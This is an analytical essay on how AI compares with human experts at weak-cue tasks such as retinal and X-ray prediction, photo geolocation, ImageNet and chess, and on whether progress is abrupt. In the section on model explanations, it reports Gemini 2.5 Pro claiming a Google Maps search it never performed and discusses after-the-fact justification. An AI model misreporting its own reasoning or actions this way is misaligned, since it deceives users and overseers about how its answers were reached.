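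General models are much further behind here than in photo location. On 200 gaps in papyri, with long and short gaps weighted equally, Claude Opus 4.8 restored 15 per cent correctly and the specialist model 45 per cent. In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of model on unpublished medieval documents from Bologna and concluded that the models could assist scholars but not replace them.

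### When do people and machines do better together?

| Task | Experts | Cases | Experts alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching faces (AUC) | 57 examiners | 20 pairs | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reading lips (words right) | 1 professional | 200 clips | 26% at most | about 50% | not tested |
| Restoring Greek (gaps right) | 2 graduate students | about 50 each | 25% | 62% | 72% |
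| Dating Latin (average error) | 23 historians | 60 texts | 31 years | 13 years | 14 years |

The 1.00 for faces is the median AUC that Phillips and colleagues got by averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores. This was better than averaging two examiners' ratings. Without the algorithm, reaching the same median took four examiners or three super-recognisers.

The rule for independent cues predicts a gain of about this size. Combining a d′ of 2.1 with one of 2.5 gives 3.2, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.99 and is hard to distinguish from perfect accuracy with only 20 pairs. The rule overestimates the gain when judges share mistakes. It predicted that the averaged judgments of ten students would match a typical examiner's AUC of 0.93, but they reached only 0.88. People and networks seem to share fewer mistakes, since Towler and colleagues found that they disagreed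 about which faces look alike.

A partner who is much weaker doesn't help, however. Adding the 2015 algorithm to an examiner brought no improvement. If two judges have independent noise of equal size, a plain average of their scores has

d′ = (d₁ + d₂) / √2

This is higher than the better judge's d′ only if the weaker judge's d′ is at least 41 per cent as large. By this formula, any algorithm with an AUC above about 0.87 would become less accurate if its ratings were averaged with a typical student's. Giving the weaker judge less weight avoids the harm, but then that judge adds little. The benefit of adding a person should therefore shrink as machines improve, and the least skilled people will stop being useful first.

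These figures also assume that the two judgements are separate. Phillips and colleagues averaged them afterwards, and no examiner saw an algorithm's score. Someone who does see it may give it too much weight or too little, as radiologists do with AI advice. The historians who dated Latin texts with the help of parallels were only about as accurate as Aeneas. McGovern and colleagues also timed specialists as they restored texts. The specialists were 1.3 minutes faster per text on average with the model, but they were faster on only 11 of the 20 texts. Its main benefit was helping them find some restorations they had missed without it.

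## Do models use the same cues as experts, and can they say which?

Neural networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's and predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which doctors had not thought possible. Researchers still can't fully say which cues the networks use. When guessing where a photo was taken, both players and models can write down their evidence, but the models match the players less closely in their explanations than in their answers.

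### Sex and age from photographs of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a Google network on photographs from about 284,000 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. They tested the network on about 13,000 other patients from the same two sources.

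The network distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7. Its estimates of age were off by 3.3 years on average in the British group, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. It was much worse at recognising smokers, with an AUC of 0.71.

Poplin and colleagues looked for the cues by training smaller networks that produced heatmaps of the regions that mattered most. Three ophthalmologists, who did not know what each heatmap was meant to explain, noted what it highlighted. For sex, they agreed that the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was highlighted in 78 per cent of heatmaps and blood vessels in 71 per cent. A heatmap shows where a cue is, but not whether the model used the disc's colour, shape or size.

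In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained another network on UK Biobank photographs in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives its AUC as 0.93, but its accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. The important region this time was the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, rather than the optic disc. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of only 0.80 on a mixed group of patients in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*. Poplin and colleagues had trained on both of the sources they tested, so their 0.97 doesn't show how well their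 network would do on photographs from unfamiliar clinics and cameras.

Other researchers measured features that a person could check. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's retinas reflected more green and blue, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. A formula that combined such measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults, or a d′ of about 1.1. Matching Poplin and colleagues' network would take about six times as many cues of the same quality, if the cues are independent. But the formula did nearly as well as Munk and colleagues' network, so how much remains unexplained depends on which network and which patients are used for comparison. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the networks' predictions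 as "elusive".

### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists widely believed they could not identify race from a scan, so success would suggest that the networks were using cues unknown to experts.

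On images from datasets not used in training, the networks predicted race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 or higher for chest CT scans. The researchers then tried to predict race from other facts about the patients, to see whether the networks might have inferred it from those.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
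| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas dimmed | about 0.95 |
| Unaltered chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

The brightest areas of an X-ray are mostly bone, so dimming them removed most of the information about bone density. This hardly mattered.

Next, the researchers degraded the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture. Networks trained on these images still identified race when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Networks did better than chance even on images of four by four pixels. But blurring the test images lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

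In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one square had AUCs from 0.60 to 0.88, depending on the square. So most parts of the image contain cues to race, and no single part is necessary.

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cues, but later work suggests that some come from how hospitals take the pictures. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the shades of grey alone reveal race. According to a summary of the evidence in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), a count of how many pixels have each shade is enough to predict race, even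 though it contains no information about shape. Another major contributor is the direction from which the X-ray is taken. Staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed, from the front, while other patients usually stand with their backs to the machine. If racial groups differ in how often they have each kind of X-ray, the direction becomes a weak cue to race.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, also attribute the networks' success to how hospitals take the images rather than to anatomy. This is weak support, because the automated tool they used ranked the correct difference first in only 47 per cent of test cases.

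Studies of heart scans support the same conclusion. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR* (2024) reports that networks predicted race very accurately from MRI scans, but responded mostly to fat under the skin and flaws in the image. They still predicted race well after the researchers removed the heart from the images. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks that predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound also worked at another institution, but those that predicted race did not. The researchers concluded that the networks had inferred race from other characteristics that differ between groups.

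The most likely explanation is that networks combine many weak cues, some from the body and others from the equipment and how staff use it. No one has yet shown how much each contributes.

### Why trends in human skill could not have predicted these abilities

Doctors did not know how to tell a person's sex from an image of the retina, so even the best of them were presumably close to guessing, and the first network that worked was already better than they were. Forecasters therefore could not watch AI advance through levels of human skill, as they could in GeoGuessr.

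Earlier AI results would not have helped much either, because a forecaster who extrapolated from them would have expected little. Banerjee and colleagues mention a model trained on knee X-rays that could not identify race. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays had reached an AUC of only 0.66, and Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the training method caused the low score.

The tools already existed, however. Poplin and colleagues followed the same training procedure as Google's 2016 program for diabetic retinopathy, but gave the network different facts to predict. A network can also pick up such information without being trained to. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, gave it a new final layer, and trained only that layer to predict race, reaching AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. A forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have expected networks to find things in medical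 images that doctors had missed, but had no good way to predict which things or how accurately networks would detect them.

### How experiments tell genuine cues from shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

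Suppose a network trains on equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals. Half of the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, compared with one in twenty at the second, and only the first prints a small mark on its images. In the combined data, the mark is about 2.6 times as likely to appear on an X-ray with pneumonia as on one without. Within the first hospital, every image has the mark, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't help identify which patients have pneumonia.

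Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on where people will use the model. The black tape on the Street View car is a legitimate cue to Ghana in GeoGuessr, but it doesn't help locate a holiday photograph. Experts use such cues too; players in Talreja and colleagues' study sometimes cited the camera's quality or the car.

The most common check for shortcuts is to test a model on data from somewhere else, as the heart ultrasound researchers did. A model that depends on one hospital's habits should do worse at another. But a model that uses a shortcut can still pass this test if both hospitals share the habit behind it. Many hospitals, for example, X-ray their sickest patients in bed.

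Researchers can also hold the suspected shortcut constant. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and the networks still predicted race well. Differences between hospitals or machines therefore can't be the main explanation, but differences in how staff use the same machine still could be.

Another approach is to remove the suspected cue. Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to a box around the lungs and trained a network to diagnose disease from them. They then measured how well a new final layer could predict race, much as Banerjee and colleagues had. On images from another hospital, cropping reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis. On images from the hospital used in training, cropping made no difference to race prediction. Even without cropping, the AUCs for race were far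 below the 0.80 to 0.86 in the earlier study. Sutariya and Petersen had used only frontal views and had varied the training images, both of which reduce the use of shortcuts.

Removing a cue to test whether a model uses it can be misleading when cues overlap. If a network can identify race from almost any part of an X-ray, removing one part changes little, even if the network normally uses that part.

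A more informative method is to edit one feature of an image and see whether the model's prediction changes. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to find the features that most affected a network's predictions. The generator then produced versions of each image with more or less of one feature, and a panel of experts tried to work out what had changed.

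One of their networks predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Paler blood vessels raised the predicted probability, as a doctor would expect, but so did thicker eyeliner. Anaemia is common in women of reproductive age, so the network had probably learned to associate make-up with being female. A heatmap might have highlighted only the eyelid, and a doctor could have mistaken that for evidence of a medical sign there.

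In the edited X-rays, more visible bones made the network more likely to predict that a patient was Black. Gichoya and colleagues' networks worked almost as well without bone density, so bone visibility can be only one of several cues. For sex, the network associated more visible vessels behind the retina with men, the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. The panel suspected that a peculiarity of the dataset explained this. Editing can reveal which features change a network's answer, though the experts sometimes couldn't describe what had changed in an image. Finding out why a feature goes with the answer takes further research.

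### How closely do models' explanations match the experts'?

A model that answers in text can also be asked for its reasons. GeoRC, a benchmark by Talreja and colleagues, compares such reasons with the 800 explanations that Casapu and two other Champion players wrote for 500 scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves.

To score an explanation, a small language model compares each of its statements with all of an expert's statements about the same scene and rates the best match from 0 to 100. The average is the *precision*, or how much of the explanation the expert's account supports. Running the comparison the other way gives the *recall*, or how much of the expert's account the explanation covers. The two combine into a single score

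F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

which is high only if both are. The table shows averages over scenes, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.

| Source of the explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with each other | 55 | 65 | 57 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 48 | 44 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 44 | 43 | 91% |
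| GPT-5 | 50 | 42 | 42 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52 | 38 | 40 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model | 24 | 48 | 29 | 69% |
| Llama 3.2, a small open model | 22 | 37 | 24 | 58% |
| Model told the place but shown no image | 28 | 20 | 18 | – |
| Expert's account of a different scene | 3 | 3 | 2 | – |

The automatic score for a typical explanation differed from the experts' own grade by about 12 points. Averaging over hundreds of scenes removes most of this error, so the 13-point gap between the experts and GPT-4.1 is not due to chance.

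GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 of any model but named the right country much less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F1 was almost the same. So among the large models, those that explained scenes more like an expert did not locate them more accurately.

The model that saw no image was given only the city and country, and it scored 18 by using general knowledge to invent plausible evidence. Talreja and colleagues conclude from this that the small open models extract very little from the pictures. That may be too harsh, because the model without an image was given the right place every time, while the small models had to work it out and named the wrong country in 31 to 42 per cent of scenes.

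### Do models decide first and justify afterwards?

Talreja and colleagues observe that a model's text tends to go straight to a conclusion and then support it with evidence, whereas experts consider several countries and narrow them down.

Some of their examples are hard to explain otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a scene of Indian farmland in Egypt and identified a distant factory as a particular Egyptian sugar plant. For a scene in Ukraine, it got the country right but wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the location. It had no access to Google Maps, so no such search can have contributed to its answer.

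The order of the text is weaker evidence. The prompt asked models to guess the location and then identify the evidence for it, so models that began with a conclusion were following the prompt. But the experts had two pages of guidelines that told them to follow their actual thought process. These guidelines probably also made the experts' explanations more alike.

A low F1 could also mean that models use the same cues as experts but write down different ones, since experts leave cues out too. Suppose a scene has ten useful cues and each expert mentions six at random. On average, an expert's account will include 60 per cent of the cues another expert mentions. If a model uses all ten cues but mentions only four at random, on average 60 per cent of the cues it mentions will still match an expert's, but it will mention only 40 per cent of the expert's cues. Leaving out cues at random therefore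 lowers the model's recall but not its precision.

Gemini 3 Pro comes fairly close to this pattern, with a precision of 52 and a recall of 38. The fairest figure for the experts is about 60 on both measures, because the choice of which expert in a pair counts as the reference is arbitrary. Gemini 3 Pro therefore falls short mostly in recall. GPT-4.1 fits the pattern less well because it falls short by similar amounts on both measures. Its explanations contain more statements that the experts would not have made.

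Recall may also be low because the model never detected the cue. The experts often relied on tiny details that the models did not mention, such as distant snow poles in Norway or the striped ends of a bridge in Panama. Talreja and colleagues suspect that models lose such details when converting an image into numbers. In one example, they shrank a scene to 256 pixels wide. A person could still see the power lines, but Gemma 3, a small open model, changed its guess from North Dakota to Ukraine.

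The large models clearly don't invent all of their evidence, since their F1 was more than twice that of the model that saw no image. Still, an accurate description of a scene doesn't prove that the model used those details to reach its answer. A model could recognise Galicia from the vegetation and then mention the signposts because people usually do.

Experts' accounts have the same weakness. Casapu may respond to cues he couldn't name, and Goldberg's psychologists seem to have relied less on patterns than specialists in their field believed. GeoRC therefore measures how closely models' explanations match experts' explanations, not whether either identifies the cues actually used.

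A more direct test would be to replace Spanish signposts with Portuguese ones and leave the rest of the scene alone. Just erasing a signpost might change nothing, since Opus 4.8 did almost as well with half of every picture blanked out. If a model that cites the signposts relies on them, the replacement should raise its estimated odds of Portugal. If the odds don't rise, its explanation is probably a justification after the fact. The same test would work on Casapu.

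## How long did the crossings take, and were they abrupt?

AI took about 49 years to go from a beginner's level at chess to the best player's, but only about three to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's at naming what a picture shows. Most of the measured crossings on weak-cue tasks were also quick. It is harder to say whether the crossings were abrupt, because the same advance can look large on one score and small on another.

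### Three durations

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) divides a task's history into three periods: from the first attempt to the level of an untrained person, from there to the level of the best expert, and from then onwards. The table's figures for chess, Go and ImageNet (an image-labelling test) come from AI Impacts. Those for limit poker, where the rules fix bet sizes, come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. The other rows are based on the dates of the systems and on the people who took the same tests. A dash means the data is missing.

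| Task | First attempt to untrained person | Untrained person to expert | Progress beyond the expert | Expert level used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) | over 14 years | highest human rating |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (to 2017) | over 3 years | top-ranked player |
| Limit poker | over 14 years | 18 years (1997–2015) | – | unbeatable play |
| ImageNet | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | over 5 years | better of two annotators |
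| Locating photographs | about 8 years | about 7 years (2016–2023) | – | typical Champion player |
| Matching faces | – | 2 years (2015–2017) | – | typical forensic examiner |
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy | – | at most 20 years (1996–2016) | – | typical ophthalmologist |
| Reading lips | – | – (passed in 2016) | – | one professional |
| Restoring Greek inscriptions | – | – (passed by 2022) | – | two graduate students |
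| Dating Latin inscriptions | – | – (passed by 2025) | – | average of 23 historians |
| Diagnosing hard scans, general models | – | unfinished in mid-2026 | – | panel of radiologists |
| Forecasting world events | – | about level in 2026 | – | team of ten professionals |

Some of the gaps will probably stay empty. For example, nobody has asked untrained people to restore Greek inscriptions, and any working program would beat them because most of them can't read Greek.

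The dates in the photo-location row are rough. Haas and colleagues date the first modern attempt to 2008. The 2016 date for reaching an untrained person's level is a guess, because it compares errors measured on different kinds of images. PlaNet's median error that year was a little over 750 km on Flickr photographs, while the six volunteers in *GeoAgent* had a median error of 996 km on Street View scenes.

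The rows also end at different human levels. The chess row ends at the highest rating any person had reached, while the face-matching row ends at the median examiner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the average player a rating of 1500 and a professional about 2200. Chess programs gained roughly 43 points a year over the whole human range, so at that pace they would have needed about 16 years to go from average to professional. That is a fairer comparison with the two years for faces, though still much longer.

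Timing may explain a good part of the difference. All the dated crossings at weak-cue tasks ended after 2012, when neural networks trained on fast graphics chips became the dominant method for image recognition, while the chess crossing was over by 2006. We can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the decade.

### ImageNet, from five untrained testers to two annotators

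ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers released in 2009. From 2010, programs competed in an annual contest to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each picture, and its answer counted as right if one of the five was correct.

AI Impacts had no figure for untrained people, so its researchers and a few friends took the test themselves. The five of them had no time limit and got between 74 and 89 per cent right. The median was 81 per cent, an error rate of 19 per cent. The best program in the 2010 contest had an error rate of 28.2 per cent. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet reached 15.3 per cent and became the first entrant to beat the human median.

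The figure of "over 14 years" before that depends on the starting point. AI Impacts counts from LeNet, a pioneering image network from 1998, and assumes that someone had tried earlier. Counting from the first ImageNet contest would give two years.

The expert level comes from two annotators, who learned many of the categories by practising on a few hundred pictures. The better of them then got 5.1 per cent of 1,500 test pictures wrong. In 2015 a network by He and colleagues got 4.5 per cent wrong, completing a crossing that took three years.

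The annotator's error rate was measured on 1,500 pictures, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4.0 to 6.2 per cent. Any rate in that range would put the crossing in 2015. The best network of 2014 still had an error rate of 6.7 per cent, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that Microsoft's networks reached 4.94 per cent in February 2015 and 3.6 per cent that December.

The estimate depends more on the starting point. AI entered the human range in about 2011 if measured against the weakest of the five testers, so the crossing would have taken four years, or in about 2013 if measured against the best, so it would have taken two. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also gives two years for the crossing, but it calls the annotator's 5.1 per cent the level of an *average* human and sets the superhuman level at half that error, which machines reached in 2017. By that definition, AI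 took four years to go from beginner to superhuman.

Neither page shows how well a talented person with years of practice could do, because people don't compete at labelling ImageNet images. The paper on the February 2015 network reports that people mostly confused similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or forgot that a category existed. Someone who had memorised all 1,000 categories would have made fewer of these mistakes. Researchers have since found that about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a small lead near the top may partly reflect errors in the answer key, as it can in medical tests.

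### Why chess and Go took so much longer

The first complete chess program, from 1957, seems to have played at about the level of a human beginner, a rating of 800, though that figure comes from a diagram with no stated source. In 2006, 49 years later, a program called Rybka reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show that a program has the higher rating overall. Using 1997 as the end point would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

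Programs kept improving after that, and by July 2020 the best had a rating of 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. They had gained 43 a year on the way from beginner to champion, so progress doesn't seem to have sped up or stalled at the best human level. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because recent ratings come mostly from games between programs.

In chess, AI spent almost no time below the human range and half a century inside it. In ImageNet, it spent a long time below the range and very little inside it. A likely reason is that untrained people are much better at recognising objects than at playing chess. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess plays badly, so a simple program that knows the rules can match them. But everybody has had a lifetime of practice at seeing, so a program has to be good before it can match anyone at naming objects. Photo location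 would fall somewhere between chess and ImageNet, because untrained GeoGuessr players can recognise a road or a palm tree but don't know where the signposts come from.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs had passed beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The match was only three games, but by October a newer version was winning 89 of 100 games against the May version, odds of about 8 to 1. If the May version had more than an 11 per cent chance of beating Ke Jie in a game (odds of about 1 to 8), the newer one would have won more than half its games against him.

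A long crossing can end quickly, as it did in Go. Programs spent over 30 years between the level of a beginner and that of the best human player, but none beat a professional in an even game until late 2015. About two years later, no human could match them.

The 18-year figure for limit poker probably overstates how long the crossing took. It counts up to 2015, when a program came so close to perfect play that nobody could beat it, which is a harder standard to meet than beating the best person. An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates Polaris to 2007, only ten years after programs had become better than the average player.

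### Measuring a jump in years

To compare jumps in different technologies, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures how many years early an advance arrived. If a record rises from x₀ to x₁ after t years, and had been rising by r a year before that, the size of the jump is

(x₁ − x₀) / r − t

For example, suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, which is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point clearly departed from it.

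A study of 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the trends. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. On average, 1.4 per cent of new records in a trend were large, robust jumps.

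These rates overstate how often technology in general jumps, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even some famous breakthroughs were not jumps by this measure. Penicillin did not bring the fall in American syphilis deaths forward by ten years, and the rating of the best chess program had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

Jumps were most common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, where 13 of 16 trends had at least one. Among measures closer to what people wanted the product to do, only two of six had a jump, and neither was large. Accuracy at reading scans or matching faces seems more like the second kind of measure, though six trends are too few to conclude much from.

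AlexNet did not count as a ten-year jump either. The best error rate in the contest fell by about 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and by another 9.4 in 2012. (The 2012 figure uses an AlexNet entry with 16.4 per cent error, slightly worse than its best.) That is about four years of progress in one, which puts AlexNet three years early. But the raw error rate may be the wrong scale, because halving an error of 2 per cent is probably harder than cutting 50 per cent to 49. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet four years early using the logarithm of the error, and six using its reciprocal. All three figures rest on a trend only two years long.

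The survey's ten-year threshold could also miss abrupt crossings by AI. Whether a crossing is abrupt depends on the size of the jump relative to the width of the human range. If a machine normally takes two or three years to cross that range, a jump equal to four years of progress could take it from below an ordinary person to above the experts and still fall short of the threshold.

The measure also doesn't work when there was no earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. The number in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases. Telling a man's retina from a woman's is nearly such a case, since neither doctors nor machines could do it before the first network that worked.

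### One advance, several sizes

Photo geolocation has a longer record of results than ImageNet had in 2012. Haas and colleagues list the results of successive systems on the same set of about 3,000 Flickr photographs. The last row shows PIGEOTTO, the Stanford team's system for ordinary photographs.

| System | Year | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 2016 | 8.5% | 24.8% | 48.4% |
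| CPlaNet | 2018 | 10.2% | 26.5% | 48.6% |
| ISNs | 2018 | 10.5% | 28.0% | 49.7% |
| Translocator | 2022 | 11.8% | 31.1% | 58.9% |
| GeoDecoder | 2023 | 12.8% | 33.5% | 61.0% |
| PIGEOTTO | 2023 | 11.3% | 36.7% | 72.4% |

PIGEOTTO was a big advance over GeoDecoder at finding the right country or region, but not the right street. From PlaNet to GeoDecoder, the share of photos located within 750 km rose by 1.8 points a year. PIGEOTTO added 11.4 points in the same year as GeoDecoder, or about six years of progress. Within 25 km it added less than three years' worth, and within 1 km it was less accurate than GeoDecoder.

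The gap between two of Anthropic's models depends on the score in the same way. Points here are what GeoGuessr would award for a guess at the median distance.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error | 181 km | 37 km | down by 80% |
| Points at that distance | 4,430 | 4,880 | up by 10% |
| Within 1 km | 18.0% | 23.7% | up by 5.7 points |

The distance error shrank almost fivefold, but the score could rise only a little, because a guess 181 km out already earns 89 per cent of the maximum.

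The top human levels are also very close together. The typical Master player was off by 174 km and the typical Champion by 151 km, a gap of 23 km or about 70 points. The difference between the two models was 144 km, about six times as large. Anyone waiting for AI to pass Master players as a warning that it would soon pass Champions would have seen it pass both at once. The gap is much wider at lower levels. Gold players were typically off by 1,714 km, so a system could spend years between Gold and Master.

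The median error can fall fivefold without a fivefold improvement on most photographs. Suppose a model places 45 out of 100 photographs within 37 km, another five between 37 and 181 km, and the rest farther away. Its median error is about 181 km. If a new model places those five within 37 km too, but does no better on the other 95, its median falls to about 37 km. The real improvement was probably broader, since the share within 1 km also rose, but we can't tell how broad from the median alone.

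The drop in error from 181 to 37 km also reflects the difference between a smaller class of model and a larger one, not progress from an older model to a newer one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026. Opus 5 is newer, since Opus 4.8 was still the current Opus model when Mythos 5 came out in June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*. Measuring how far Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend would require the errors of the best earlier models on the same photographs, which Anthropic did not publish. Mythos 5 doesn't help, because it is a variant of Mythos Preview and slightly worse at this task.

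METR (2026), a research group that tests what AI models can do, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, although the tasks were too easy to show the model's limits. An on-trend advance in software could still move a model past several levels of GeoGuessr player at once.

### Do larger models gain abilities suddenly?

Researchers have argued about the same problem in language models since 2022, when Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then scored much better. If abilities arrive this way, forecasters can't predict them by testing small models.

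Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of the scoring. A model that gets each digit of a sum right 70 per cent of the time will get a whole ten-digit answer right only 3 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. That rises to 11 per cent when accuracy per digit is 80 per cent, 35 per cent when it is 90, and 60 per cent when it is 95. Accuracy on whole answers therefore stays near zero and then surges, even if accuracy per digit improves steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold.

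This explains some of the jumps, but apparently not all. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that smoother scores made the improvement continuous for only some of the abilities. Du and colleagues compared models by their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by their size. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain point, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

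Luck in training may explain other sudden jumps. A model starts training with random internal numbers, so two models of the same size can end up with different abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some tasks, such as adding longer numbers than those in training, each model either mostly succeeds or mostly fails. The proportion that succeed rises gradually with model size. But someone who trains only one model of each size will probably see failures at sizes where most models fail and successes at sizes where most succeed, which looks like a sudden jump.

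Even then, the jump is partly real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that the successful group appears abruptly once models reach a minimum size. The survey also cites Sun and Wang, who object that most evidence for sharp jumps comes from a handful of well-known models. Companies rarely train a frontier model repeatedly to see how much the results vary.

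The latest replies study training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed small models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each. Abilities appeared sharply when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task, and the timing differed from run to run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together partway through training. These are good reasons to think some jumps are real. But they occurred while a single small model was training, and the public sees only finished models, so they don't show that one release will be abruptly better than the last.

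The question was still open as of October 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the abilities as emergent but notes that others contest this.

Using a continuous score avoids sudden jumps that come from a threshold, but the choice of scale still affects how large a step looks. In photo location, kilometres and GeoGuessr points are both continuous, yet the step from Opus 5 to Mythos Preview looks larger on one than on the other.

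The number of cues is also a reason to expect fairly smooth improvement on weak-cue tasks. GeoGuessr players, for example, use hundreds of cues. Even if a model learned each one suddenly, it would learn them at different times, so its average score would climb in many small steps. A sudden jump would require an improvement that helps with most cues at once, such as the ability to see small details. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead to better vision and more knowledge of the world, and better vision is an improvement of this kind.

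### A check without pictures: forecasting world events

Forecasting is a weak-cue task with no images. To estimate how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, a forecaster combines past sales, news reports and many other cues, none of which settles the question. Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

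| Season | Bots' score | Professionals ahead by more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

A 20-point gap closed to almost nothing in about a year. Over the first four seasons the bots had, if anything, been falling behind. On that trend they would never have caught up, so AI Impacts' formula gives no sensible number for the size of the jump.

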